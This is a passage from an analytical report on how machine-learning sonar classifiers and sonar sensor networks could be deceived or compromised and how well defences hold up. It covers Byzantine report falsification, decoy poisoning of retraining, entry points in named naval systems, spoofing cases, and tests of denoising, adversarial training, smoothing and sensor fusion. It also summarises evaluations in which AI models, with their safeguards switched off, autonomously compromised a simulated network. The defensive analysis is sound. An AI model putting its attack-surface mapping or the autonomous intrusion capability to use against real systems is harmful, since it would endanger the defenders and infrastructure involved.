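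The one-half threshold assumes that a Byzantine node knows only what it has measured itself. Earlier researchers had assumed that Byzantine nodes know the truth, which Kailkhura and colleagues say "obviously is not satisfied in practice". In sonar it may well be, because an attacker who sends a submarine past the network knows when it will pass. If Byzantine nodes always send the opposite of the truth, the gap between detections and false alarms is

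D − F = (1 − a)(d − f) − a.

For d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the gap closes at a = 0.7/1.7, or 41 per cent. The threshold is one half only if honest nodes never err, although Kallas's review gives one half for this case as well. The attacker needs fewer informed Byzantine nodes when the honest nodes are less accurate. Byzantine nodes that pool their measurements would fall between the two cases. Kailkhura and colleagues leave such cooperation to future work.

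The theory also treats all nodes as equal, although a quiet submarine may be audible to only a few of them. Vempaty, Ray and Varshney (2012), in *False Discovery Rate Based Distributed Detection in the Presence of Byzantines*, use a simple model in which a target is detectable only within a fixed radius. In one of their examples, an average of five out of 20 sensors are close enough to detect the target, and the rest receive only noise. If five are in range and an attacker makes them all report an empty sea, the fusion centre receives no evidence of the target, although 75 per cent of the network is honest. An attacker who knows the submarine's route and can choose which nodes to capture therefore needs a large share of the nodes along that route, not of the whole network.

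Honest nodes must also err independently for the network to be as reliable as calculated. Suppose half of each node's false alarms have a shared cause, such as storms, which makes all nine nodes falsely report a target at once 5 per cent of the time. Each node's false alarm probability is still 0.1, but the network's rises from 0.0009 to 0.05 without any attacker. A designer who assumed independence could easily mistake those alarms for tampering.

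Errors on the link are less serious in theory. If each bit has a chance e of arriving reversed, the gap is multiplied by a further factor of 1 − 2e, and the one-half threshold does not change. For the nine-node network with a third of the nodes flipping their reports, a 10 per cent error rate on the link lowers the detection probability from 0.73 to 0.69 and raises the false alarm probability from 0.20 to 0.25.

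Missing messages matter more, and an attacker can cause them under water by jamming. Suppose an attacker blocks the messages from exactly three of the nine nodes. If the fusion centre counts a missing message as 0, it now needs five 1s from six nodes, and its detection probability falls to 0.66, the same as if the attacker had captured the three nodes and made them always send 0. If it instead leaves out the silent nodes and requires four 1s from the remaining six, its detection probability is 0.90 and its false alarm probability is 0.001.

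No voting rule can protect the result if the fusion centre is compromised. Consensus among the nodes removes this single point of failure but gives each node more influence over the result.

The most serious failure for a sonar network occurs when one sound deceives several honest nodes. The nearest equivalent in radio is the emulation attack Kallas describes, in which a transmitter imitates the owner of a frequency band so that honest receivers report the band as occupied. The Byzantine share in such an attack is zero, so the formula for false reports gives a factor of 1, the same as it would without tampering.

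Counting each deceived node as Byzantine does not fix the theory, because the nodes are deceived together rather than independently. Two attacks on a nine-node network with no ship present show the difference. In the first, each node independently has a one-in-three chance of being Byzantine, and Byzantine nodes always report a target. In the second, every node is honest, but a loudspeaker plays ship noise a third of the time, and all the nodes report a target whenever it does. A given node has a 40 per cent chance of reporting a target in both cases, but the network's false alarm probability is 0.27 in the first and 0.33 in the second.

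The difference grows with the size of the network. With 101 nodes and a majority rule, the false alarm probability falls to about 0.02 in the Byzantine case, because the Byzantine nodes are now very unlikely to tip the vote. It stays at 0.33 in the loudspeaker case, because each added node within range picks up the same sound. Under a majority rule, a loudspeaker succeeds if it can deceive more than half the nodes, without the attacker having to capture any. One-bit reports also omit the loudness and arrival time that could expose the loudspeaker.

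## Evidence from systems at sea

The theory of false reports starts from each node's detection and false alarm probabilities. Public accounts of three machine-learning sonar systems in use or on trial in 2026 give neither number, but they describe how each system carries a sound from the water to an operator in enough detail to identify where an attacker could enter. Most of the detail comes from the companies that sell the systems, and the navies involved have said very little about how well the classifiers work.

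### RIMPAC: a classifier that learns during the mission

In July 2026, at the Rim of the Pacific exercise (RIMPAC) off Hawaii, the US Navy tried out SensorMAX, Lockheed Martin's sonar classifier. Two MH-60R helicopters dropped sonobuoys, which are floating hydrophones that radio the sound they pick up to an aircraft, and SensorMAX helped the crews identify targets. According to Lockheed Martin (2026), one crew can follow eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as with older equipment.

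When a new target appears, operators on the ground label its sound, retrain the model and send a small update over an encrypted link to the helicopter and the fleet. Lockheed Martin says each retraining takes under five minutes.

The best-known performance figure comes from a trial before RIMPAC, against a standard training target. A Lockheed Martin engineer told Fabey, in *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, that SensorMAX had cut seven and a half minutes from the initial detection phase, where the company had expected five. The system's Navy sponsors then asked to try it at RIMPAC "on the real thing". The engineer considers SensorMAX ready for real operations. Navy officials, Fabey writes, are not discussing their immediate plans for new anti-submarine technology. Peck (2026), in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, also takes the system's abilities from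 the company's release. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) announced successful joint tests with the United States of seabed-warfare equipment at RIMPAC, which shows that navies are interested but is not evidence about any particular classifier.

Retraining on fresh recordings can let decoys corrupt the training data. If a decoy plays an unfamiliar noise and an operator labels it "submarine", the next update will train the classifier on every helicopter to identify the decoy as a submarine. The operator has to choose the label quickly and with little to check it against, since a submarine on patrol broadcasts no identity. When an update is based on only a few clips, each wrong label also has a large effect, as it did when Dahme mislabelled 48 trucks. Encrypting the link does not prevent this, because the update is genuine. A test on older recordings could catch some of the damage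 before the update goes out, but Lockheed Martin does not mention one.

### Lanternfish: an alert with nobody in between

The Royal Navy (2026) describes Lanternfish as a six-week exercise by Britain, Australia and the United States on protecting undersea infrastructure. Its account covers divers, a small remotely operated submersible and an autonomous survey vehicle. It mentions a wider set of sensors but not machine-learning sonar or automatic alerts.

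Seapower Magazine's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026) is a press release by Anduril, a US defence company. Anduril says that a sonar called Sea Spear detected, followed and classified an underwater drone in a channel. The sonar passed the track to Seabed Sentry, Anduril's undersea node, which published it to the company's Lattice software. Lattice sent it to the Navy's command system, and an operator saw it on a screen seconds later. Sea Spear is a passive sonar, and its maker, Ultra Maritime, paired it with buoys that send out pulses to fix a target's position, according to Navy Leaders' *Ultra Maritime Showcases Counter-UUV Tech To AUKUS Allies* (2026).

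Anduril calls this an "operator-free alert system", although a person still sees the alert and decides how to respond. Nobody now looks at each detection before relaying it by hand, which removes a chance to notice something odd. The whale buoy's analyst had the shape of each call and a day to consider it, whereas the Lanternfish operator gets a finished track within seconds. Anduril does not say whether the operator can retrieve the sound behind the track.

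Anduril reports that the sonar "consistently" detected and classified medium and large drones, but gives no false alarm rate, which matters more for an automatic alert. A sonar that made one decision a minute and raised a false alert once in a thousand decisions would produce 1.4 false alerts a day with no attacker present. In a harbour that sees a real intruder once a year, nearly every alert would be false, and an adversary who added two or three a day could make operators stop checking them.

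The other weak point is how easily outside sensors can connect. Lattice accepted another company's tracks with no custom software on either side. This is useful to a navy with many suppliers, but the system also needs a way to determine which sensors to trust, because a compromised sonar that sends well-formed tracks would look like any other.

### Andreman: listening buoys on a satellite link

Andreman, a young company in Los Angeles, makes a floating buoy called PEARL that hangs hydrophones in the water and sends their data by satellite to its OBSIDIAN software. Burgess (2026), in *Andreman Fills Gap in Persistent Passive Acoustic Undersea Coverage*, reports that the buoy is about three feet square, weighs around 70 pounds and runs on solar power for six months or more. OBSIDIAN computes spectrograms, works out the direction sounds come from and fuses the data from several buoys. All the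 performance claims come from Andreman. The company owns and operates the buoys and sells customers the coverage. Its chief executive, Matej Cernosek, told Burgess that it has contracts with the US Navy but would not discuss customers in detail.

Streaming sound ashore helps defenders because analysts can check the original recording, which an acoustic link is too slow to carry. But the buoy floats unattended for months, within reach of anyone with a boat, and it accepts software updates by satellite. In *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors*, Wright (2024) considers the most likely source of attacks on naval sensors to be insiders who introduce malware through software and firmware updates. Wright adds that such malware can lie dormant until a particular signal arrives, and that the signal could be a sound in the water.

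The table sets out what an attacker would have to reach in each design.

| Entry point | SensorMAX | Lanternfish chain | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound in the water | Water around the sonobuoys | Water around the Sea Spear sonar | Water around the buoys, which may drift |
| Sensor hardware | Sonobuoys, which last only a short time | Sonar and Seabed Sentry under water | A buoy afloat for six months |
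| Training data | New sounds that operators label during the mission | Not described | Not described |
| Node's software | Updates that reach aircraft in flight | Software that takes in other makers' tracks | Updates by satellite |
| Message link | Sonobuoy radio and the encrypted link to the ground | Each handover from sonar to Navy screen | Satellite uplink |
| Fusion centre | Ground station that retrains the model | Lattice and the Navy's command system | OBSIDIAN and the contractor's network |

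### Has anyone deceived a sonar classifier?

There appears to be no public case of anyone deliberately deceiving a machine-learning sonar classifier at sea. Wright comes closest, listing disguised sonar targets among examples of adversaries degrading a ship's sensors, but names no incident and does not say that a classifier was deceived.

The absence of publicly reported attacks is weak evidence that none has happened. A navy that discovered one would have good reason to keep it secret, since announcing it would confirm to the attacker that it worked and show others where the system is weak. The attacker would also have reason to keep quiet, in order to use the method again. The navy may never find out, because a submarine that the classifier misses triggers no alarm to investigate. The recordings that could show whether an attack took place are usually secret.

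Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that such tampering has happened, and that one case in twenty would become public. The absence of public reports then lowers the estimate only to 19 per cent. If nine cases in ten became public, it would lower the estimate to 2 per cent. There has also been little opportunity for tampering so far, at least with the newest systems. SensorMAX and the Lanternfish chain were in trials as recently as July.

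False satellite positions and ship identities are much better documented, partly because outsiders can see them. In June 2017, the master of a ship near the Russian port of Novorossiysk found that the satellite-navigation receiver placed the ship at an airport more than 30 kilometres away. That August, David Hambling reported in *New Scientist* that at least 20 other ships nearby had the same problem. Nobody has publicly proved who sent the false signals.

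The second case concerns the Automatic Identification System. In June 2021, public tracking sites showed a British destroyer, HMS Defender, and a Dutch frigate, HNLMS Evertsen, leaving Odesa at night and sailing to within about two nautical miles of Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in Crimea. Webcams showed both ships still in Odesa, as H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News. The false tracks looked real, and exposing them required an independent sensor.

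False satellite positions and false ship identities could both affect a sonar network without anyone touching a hydrophone. Software needs the positions of drifting buoys to fuse their data. If a buoy gets its position from satellites, a false signal that moves it by 1.5 kilometres can do as much harm as shifting its sound by one second. False ship identities could make correct sonar data look wrong. In 2021, a hydrophone off Sevastopol would have detected no warships, but operators who checked it against the reported ship identities would have found warships listed there.

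### RAND's case for simpler deception

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US policy institute, imagine an enemy trying to hide a valuable object from US cameras, radar and signals intelligence. They conclude that attacks using calculated perturbations pose less risk than academic research implies, because they are hard to design and deploy, and cheaper ordinary methods often work better.

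The researchers' main evidence is a field trial with a Jeep and a camera drone. They computed patterned patches to confuse three object-detection models that they knew completely. On digital images, the patches cut detection almost to zero. When they printed the patches and attached them to the Jeep, the effect disappeared once the drone climbed above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. They estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic distances.

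An attack has to keep working for as long as the target is being observed. The team calculates that a patch that succeeds in 99 per cent of video frames would still let the model identify the vehicle correctly every 3.3 seconds, which is often enough to track it. At the same success rate, a sonar classifier that labels five-second clips would get one right about every eight minutes, or seven in an hour's passage. That is still enough to notice a ship if the attack's failures are spread out at random. But ship noise changes slowly, so an attack that works on one clip may well work on the next fifty.

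A second experiment suggests that keeping the model secret offers little protection. A simple network correctly classified 73 per cent of images from a standard set of small photographs. An attacker with full knowledge of the model reduced this to 8 per cent, and one who knew neither the design nor the training data reduced it to 18 per cent. In these tests, getting the perturbation to the sensor was much harder than computing it.

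Radar is a better guide than the Jeep test to whether the argument applies to sonar, because a loudspeaker, unlike a printed patch, can be turned up. A transmitter can put false information into a radar image that fools people as well as software, and Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues see no reason for an enemy to settle for noise that fools only the software. By the same reasoning, an enemy with a loudspeaker in the water would do better to imitate a cargo ship than to compute a faint perturbation like the simulated interferer's.

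If nobody checks the sounds that the classifier dismisses, a perturbation that fools only the classifier is enough to hide a target. In RAND's scenario, people review only the positive detections, and at Lanternfish only detections reached the operator's screen. RAND's study also covered only hiding and left decoys for later work, so its low estimate of the risk does not extend to false targets.

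Current wars include simple deception that requires no knowledge of any model. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls that a first mission at a command post in Pokrovsk, Ukraine, in January 2025 was to make a fake radio call because Russian forces were known to be listening.

RAND's researchers also conclude from the contest between radar and jamming in the Second World War that the side that notices a defeated system and replaces it sooner gains the advantage. When they hid vehicles under bright reflectors in simulated radar images, their model's precision score fell from 57 to 32 per cent, and retraining restored it to 56. SensorMAX's five-minute cycle therefore looks valuable, although a decoy could enter the training data through it. Retraining can start only after someone has noticed the attack, and the researchers say the time this takes depends partly on luck.

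### Cheaper ways into the network

RAND's researchers leave out attackers who are already inside the defender's computers. They reason that getting in is hard, and that anyone who manages it can do worse things than adjust a classifier's input. The case that getting in is hard has weakened in 2026.

The UK government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on December 1, 2026. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised it without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2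 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The test conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The test did not involve sonar or any military system. Irregular, another evaluator, judged in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on tasks that test evasion, against 51 for its predecessor, so the risk to a network with alert defenders may have grown less than the Zero Energy result suggests.

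Flaws in sensors are also getting easier to find. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) describes weaknesses in connected devices and their embedded software. A buoy with a satellite link and remote updates is this kind of device, though no public evidence suggests that PEARL has any of those flaws.

An intruder can do little through an acoustic link that carries 150 bits a second, so easier intrusion first threatens the above-water parts of a sonar network: the ground station that retrains SensorMAX, the software that passes tracks to a Navy screen, and the contractor's computers that run the buoys. Someone who controls one of these could relabel a training clip or delete a track. Such a small change could go unnoticed for longer than the destructive attacks the RAND researchers had in mind.

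## Tests of defences for the signal and the classifier

A defender can make the classifier harder to deceive by cleaning the signal, choosing different features, changing the training, running several models, or checking the result against another kind of sensor. An intruder who deletes a track at a ground station does not have to deceive the classifier, but other attackers do.

No one appears to have published a test of any of these defences against a deliberate attack on ship noise. The closest well-studied case is automatic modulation classification, in which a radio receiver works out how an unknown transmitter has encoded its data. Like a ship classifier, the receiver has to classify a noisy signal from an uncooperative source. Other evidence comes from work on birdsong and on an uncrewed boat with radar and a camera.

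### Filtering and denoising

The simplest defence discards frequencies that the classifier does not need. In the submarine simulation, a filter that blocked everything above 800 hertz would have kept every tone and removed the interferer's visible change at 1,150 hertz. An attacker who knew of the filter would compute a signal between 100 and 800 hertz instead. Filtering would also make a real ship classifier somewhat less accurate, because ships make noise at middle and high frequencies too.

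Explosions are a cruder form of interference. *Dual-branch time–frequency domain anti-interference method for ship radiated noise signal* describes a deep-learning method for enhancing ship noise that explosions have masked, at extremely low signal-to-noise ratios. The method may not work against calculated perturbations, because they can be faint and last as long as the ship's noise, while explosions are short and loud.

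Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, trained a denoiser for a radio classifier that distinguishes 24 signal types. They mixed each clean signal x with random noise n,

xₜ = t x + (1 − t) n,

and taught a network to recover x from the mixture. At t = 1 the signal is clean, and at t = 0 only noise is left. In use, the denoiser treats every incoming signal as a mixture with a fixed value of t and passes its estimate of the clean signal to the classifier. A lower t means heavier denoising, which removes more of a perturbation but also more of the signal. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

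| t | No attack | Projected gradient descent, size 0.1 | Gradient attack with momentum, size 0.2 | DeepFool, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 37.7 | 39.0 | 28.8 | 34.2 |
| 0.80 | 53.5 | 45.0 | 25.8 | 50.5 |
| 0.85 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 22.8 | 60.1 |
| 0.90 | 80.4 | 37.9 | 19.2 | 71.5 |

Liu and colleagues chose 0.85 as a compromise, which lowers ordinary accuracy by ten points compared with 0.90. They report that, at this setting, accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks is at least 20.58 per cent higher than with adversarial training. This is a relative gain, equal to six or seven percentage points on accuracies of about 40 per cent. Training the denoiser took 1.21 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 14.68 hours for adversarial training.

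The denoiser works best against DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that moves a signal across a class boundary. The altered signal ends up just past the boundary, so light denoising can move it back. An attacker who expected a denoiser would push the signal further past the boundary.

A well-informed attacker could also compute the perturbation through the denoiser and the classifier together. Liu and colleagues report no such test, but one of their results suggests that it would do more damage. AutoAttack combines four methods and should harm a model at least as much as plain projected gradient descent. Yet at a perturbation size of 0.1, accuracy was 46.7 per cent under AutoAttack and 42.3 per cent under projected gradient descent. That could happen if the researchers had computed the attacks against the classifier alone.

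Ship noise is probably harder to denoise than radio signals. Radio transmitters follow published formats, so researchers can generate clean examples, but every public ship recording includes the effects of the sound's path through the water. Much of a ship's sound is also broadband noise, which a denoiser might remove. If a decoy played a cargo ship's noise, the denoiser would leave it almost unchanged because it resembles the sounds in the training data.

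### Choice of features

The classifier's features also affect how much an attacker has to change the input. A feature set helps the defender if a given change moves the score by a smaller fraction of the gap between classes.

Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022), in *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, compared several kinds of spectrogram of everyday sounds by training a ResNet-18 network on each and attacking it with six methods. Across the spectrograms, higher accuracy went with lower robustness. But wavelet spectrograms, which use long windows for low frequencies and short ones for high frequencies, gave high accuracy and took more effort to attack than the alternatives. For ship noise, Feng and colleagues found cepstral coefficients more robust than mel spectrograms, but their comparison did not use a common measure of perturbation size.

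Keeping the features secret would help only against an attacker who cannot guess them. An attacker who knows them can include their calculation in the gradient, as Bassett and colleagues did when they backpropagated the loss through a decibel spectrogram and the simulated water.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training shows the classifier attacked examples with their correct labels. In the form that Madry and colleagues published in 2017, the aim is to find the weights θ that achieve

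min over θ of E[ max over v of L(f_θ(x + v), y) ], with no cell of v larger than δ.

E is the average over the training clips. For each clip x, the inner maximum is the worst loss that a perturbation v within the limit δ can cause. The outer minimum means that training adjusts the weights to make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. Finding the exact maximum takes too long, so developers approximate it with one or more gradient steps. They repeat those steps for every clip in every round of training, so the method takes a lot of computation.

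The two-feature classifier from the gradient-attack example shows how adversarial training can prevent some errors and cause others. With z = 2x₁ − 3x₂, a cargo ship at (0.6, 0.3) scores 0.3, and a change of 0.1 in each input can move the score by 0.5 and reverse the label. Suppose the training data also contain a tanker at (0.3, 0.4). Adversarial training would favour a rule such as z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.55, which gives the two ships scores of 0.35 and −0.35. The same change now moves a score by at most 0.3, so neither label changes. However, the new rule gives less weight to hiss, so it mislabels a tanker with a strong tone and a lot of hiss, at (0.6, 0.5), as a cargo ship. This tanker scores 0.15 under the new rule, but scored −0.3 under the old one and was correctly labelled.

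Tests on sound differ on how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (2020) covers six networks and four representations of environmental sounds. Adversarial training considerably reduced their accuracy on unaltered clips, but it also forced attackers to use larger perturbations. The paper concludes that the method makes attacks harder without removing the threat.

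Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bioacoustics*, found the opposite for birdsong. They trained two networks on recordings of identified birds from a public archive and tested them on soundscapes from seven other datasets, with different recording methods and background noise. Their version of adversarial training also penalised a network when its outputs for a clean clip and its attacked copy differed. Average precision on unaltered recordings rose by a relative 10.5 per cent. One network's robustness score under attack rose from 0.74 to 0.89, but the perturbation was only 0.01, the smallest size that Feng and colleagues tried on ship spectrograms.

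The difference between training and test recordings may explain the disagreement. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint details, which help when the test clips resemble the training clips but can cause errors at a new site. If so, the method would reduce accuracy on randomly split ShipsEar clips but might help with ships that were not in the training data. Nobody seems to have run that comparison.

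More seriously, the radio results show that the protection depends on the kind of attack used in training. Liu and colleagues trained their comparison classifier on projected gradient descent attacks. Its accuracy on clean signals works out at about 63.5 per cent. It fell to 30.2 per cent under the strongest DeepFool setting and to 32.1 per cent under the strongest setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also searches for a very small change.

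Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, also found, on a different radio dataset, that adversarial training did relatively well when the training attack matched the test attack. They added a step that estimates how much each sample of the signal helps or harms the classification and deletes the most harmful samples before retraining. With the strongest perturbations tested, this raised accuracy by 25 to 51 points over the undefended classifier, depending on the gradient attack.

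To find the harmful samples, though, the receiver needs known signals that have been attacked in the same way as the unknown ones. The researchers could supply these in simulation. At sea, the defender would have to play known ship sounds while the attacker was active and hope that the attacker treated them the same way.

Small classifiers benefit less from adversarial training, which matters for nodes that run on batteries. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, compared a radio classifier of 801,675 parameters with one of 230,699, which is still larger than Soti and colleagues' compact ship classifier. When the perturbation had a thousandth of the background noise's power, the large model was right 86.3 per cent of the time and the small one 78.8. At a tenth of the noise power,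 the figures were 63.1 and 50.8. The gap under the weaker attack may only reflect the small model's lower accuracy on ordinary signals, but it widened from 7.5 to 12.3 points under the stronger one. To make the small model more robust, the researchers train it to attend to the same parts of an attacked signal as the large one.

### Randomised smoothing

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing offers a guarantee of robustness, within limits. The software makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. A small perturbation can change the labels of some copies, but it cannot greatly change the share of copies that receive each label.

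Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter turned this into a theorem in 2019. Suppose the added noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the noisy copies, more than half, receive the winning label. Then no change to the input can alter the label if its total size is below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

The total size of the changes is the square root of the sum of their squares. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For example, it is 1.28 when p is 0.9. In practice, the software estimates p from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

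The theorem covers every type of attack, including those not yet invented. In Dong and colleagues' tests, smoothing consistently beat adversarial training under the Carlini–Wagner attack. But smoothing takes more computing time, since a vote among a thousand copies means running the classifier a thousand times, and the added noise lowers accuracy.

For spectrograms of ship noise, the guaranteed radius is small compared with known attacks. The weakest attack in Feng and colleagues' study changed each of a spectrogram's 65,536 cells by 0.01, which gives a total size (L2 norm) of 2.56. If the winning class had 90 per cent of the vote, ruling out this attack would require a σ of 2, twice the standard deviation of the spectrogram values that their convolutional networks received.

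The guarantee also assumes a limit on the wrong quantity for sonar. It covers input changes up to a fixed size, but an attacker in the water is limited by the power of the sound source. How much a given source changes the spectrogram depends on its distance, the echoes, and the level already in each cell. The same added sound barely changes a loud cell but can raise a faint one by many decibels, so a limit on the loudspeaker's power does not set a fixed limit on the change in decibels.

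Smoothing the waveform instead would avoid the decibel problem, because the water changes an interferer's sound in proportion to its strength. A defender who could rule out devices above a certain loudness within a certain distance could then calculate the largest possible change. But a five-second clip at 16,000 samples a second has 80,000 samples, so interference with a tenth of the ship's amplitude has a total size about 28 times that amplitude. If the winning class had 90 per cent of the vote, the smoothing noise would need 22 times the ship's amplitude, which would leave a classifier little chance of naming the ship. The noise needed falls only in proportion to the interference, so with interference at a hundredth of the ship's amplitude, the noise would still have to be twice as strong as the ship.

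### Several models on the same data

A defender can also run different kinds of model on the same recording and treat disagreement as a warning. Rowe (2023) tested this at the Naval Postgraduate School in *Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence*. Rowe argues that attackers usually prepare to attack a neural network and that inputs that fool more than one model are very hard to find.

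Rowe's group used ship tracks, not sound, built from US Coast Guard records of the Automatic Identification System. They predicted each ship's type from ten features, such as its ratio of width to length. They then shifted the features by evenly spaced amounts and measured the accuracy of eight standard methods. Logistic neural networks, simple logistic models and naive Bayes, which treats each feature as independent evidence, lost the most accuracy. Bayesian networks and decision tables lost little. The accuracy of nearest-neighbour models did not change, and that of a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, fell only from 100 to 99.7 per cent.

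The direction of a shift could matter as much as its size. Naive Bayes did 70 per cent worse with a shift of −1 than with a shift of +1, and some models became more accurate when the researchers disturbed the data. Rowe found no major vulnerabilities, and thinks that shifts large enough to ruin accuracy are too conspicuous to be a threat.

Evenly spaced shifts are a mild test, however, because they resemble the errors of a badly calibrated sensor more than an attack that follows a gradient. The random forest's perfect starting score also suggests that tracks from the same ships may have appeared in both training and testing, which would help nearest-neighbour models in the same way. In RAND's image experiment, an attack computed without knowledge of the network still succeeded, which is a reason to doubt that attacks rarely carry over from one model to another.

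A neural network may share fewer weaknesses with a different kind of model than with another neural network. Running a simple rule beside the network, such as the loudest-frequency check that suited the simulated submarine, needs almost no extra resources. Bassett and colleagues consider neural networks ill-suited to settings where a skilled adversary can manipulate the input and mistakes have serious consequences.

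An attacker who knew all the models could search for one perturbation that raises their combined loss. This is harder than fooling a single model, but in a radio simulation one signal fooled two classifiers. A more immediate problem is that classifiers also disagree when there is no attack. Two ship classifiers that were each right 72 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would disagree on at least 40 per cent of clips, so disagreement is a poor sign of an attack unless the defender knows its normal rate.

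### Checking sonar against other kinds of sensor

A false sound picked up by one hydrophone reaches every model that uses it, but may not affect a different kind of sensor. In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) tested this on *Bauza*, an uncrewed boat that the University of Plymouth operates off the south coast of England. It carried a camera, radar and a receiver for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but no sonar.

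A separate object detector examined each sensor's display and gave every contact a confidence between 0 and 1. The system then made three checks. Did other sensors show the contact where they should? Did the positions match once the software had translated them into a common frame? Was the ship's size in its AIS message plausible for its radar echo? Each check raised or lowered the confidence by a fixed amount,

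C = C₀ + Σ sₖ bₖ,

where C₀ is the detector's own confidence, bₖ is the weight of check k, and sₖ is +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. The software keeps the result between 0 and 1. With weights of 0.3, a contact that starts at 0.7 and fails all three checks ends at zero, while one that passes them ends at 1. The operator still sees the contact, with its new score.

The researchers gathered data over several days between 2022 and 2024 and demonstrated attacks and defences on the boat at sea. The figures come from separate controlled experiments, which used 300 scenes for normal conditions and 100 for each attack. Loss is the average squared difference between the confidence and the true value, which is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one.

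| Condition | Loss without defence | Loss with fusion | Loss with best rival defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | not compared |
| Perturbed image, to create false AIS and radar contacts | 0.499 | 0.323 | 0.195 (JPEG compression) |
| Adversarial patch in the camera image | 0.254 | 0 | 0.199 (adversarial training) |
| One spoofed AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0 | not compared |
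| Three spoofed contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | not compared |
| Five spoofed contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | not compared |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 35 per cent is the fall from 0.499 to 0.323. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail from an image, did better, cutting the loss by 61 per cent. Walter and colleagues reply that compression gave more variable results, does nothing against spoofed contacts and can erase distant boats. Even with fusion, the false contacts had an average confidence of 0.54, down from 0.69 but well above 0.3, the detectors' default threshold for reporting a contact.

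The two zeros are impressive but apply to narrow cases. The patch attack affected only the camera, so nothing in the radar or AIS data confirmed it. In the comparison test, adding 197 attacked images to the camera model's training data, about a tenth of the total, cut the loss by only 22 per cent and slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. A single spoofed contact also had no other false contact to confirm it. With three and five spoofed contacts, the reduction fell to 20 and 29 per cent respectively, probably because some false AIS and radar contacts confirmed one another. Fusion also lowered the loss in normal conditions, but it nearly tripled the computing time, from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds.

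The patch result concerns cameras, and JPEG compression is a defence for images, so neither figure predicts results for hydrophones. The principle of checking sensors against each other carries over best to false surface ships. If a loudspeaker imitates a cargo ship, radar should show open water at that position. Checking sonar against AIS alone would be weaker, because an attacker could add a false AIS message with little extra effort. To fake the radar reading too, the attacker would need an object with a cargo ship's radar echo.

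These checks are hardest to apply to submarines. A submerged submarine sends no AIS messages and appears on neither radar nor camera, so the system would lower its confidence in a real submarine just as it would for a decoy. The designers would have to exempt contacts that only sonar can detect, which an attacker could then imitate. Omeke and colleagues list checks between acoustic, optical and magnetic sensors as a subject for research. A magnetic sensor could in principle detect a submarine's steel hull, but only at much shorter range than a hydrophone.

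### Do these defences suit a changing sea?

Omeke and colleagues argue that defences from other fields often fail under water. They doubt adversarial training because it needs realistic examples of underwater attacks, which are scarce. Certified defences such as randomised smoothing assume a bounded change to the input, which does not match how sound travels. Methods that look for unusual statistics struggle because the ocean's statistics keep changing.

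The calculations above support their point about certified defences. The shortage of attack examples is easier to remedy, because adversarial training generates them from ordinary recordings, but it lacks realistic examples that have passed through water. A better objective for sonar would take the maximum loss over sounds that a loudspeaker could emit, with each sound passed through a model of the path through the water before it reached the classifier.

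This would be impractical with the slow, realistic water model that Bassett and colleagues envisage. DeepShip contains nearly 34,000 five-second clips, so at three hours a clip, one round of training would take more than eleven years. A developer could instead compute a library of impulse responses once and reuse it for every clip, which takes little computation. However, the library would have to resemble the real site. Ettenhofer and colleagues' attacks failed outside their simulated rooms, and a defender who trained on simulations of the wrong water could similarly prepare for attacks that the classifier would never face.

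The changing ocean is a harder problem for these defences, although adversarial training may also help classifiers cope with it. Heinrich and colleagues' birdsong networks gained accuracy from adversarial training where conditions differed from the training data. *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* describes a classifier that learns to ignore the effects of a ship's range, the water depth and the wind speed. "Adversarial" there refers to a contest inside the training process, not to an attacker. The method reached the best reported results on a 12-class version of ShipsEar, but nobody has shown that it resists a calculated perturbation.

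Aubard and colleagues cite a study in which training with added noise improved the precision score of an object detector for active sonar images by 8.9 per cent. This is also a gain in robustness to general disturbance, and it does not measure how the detector would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

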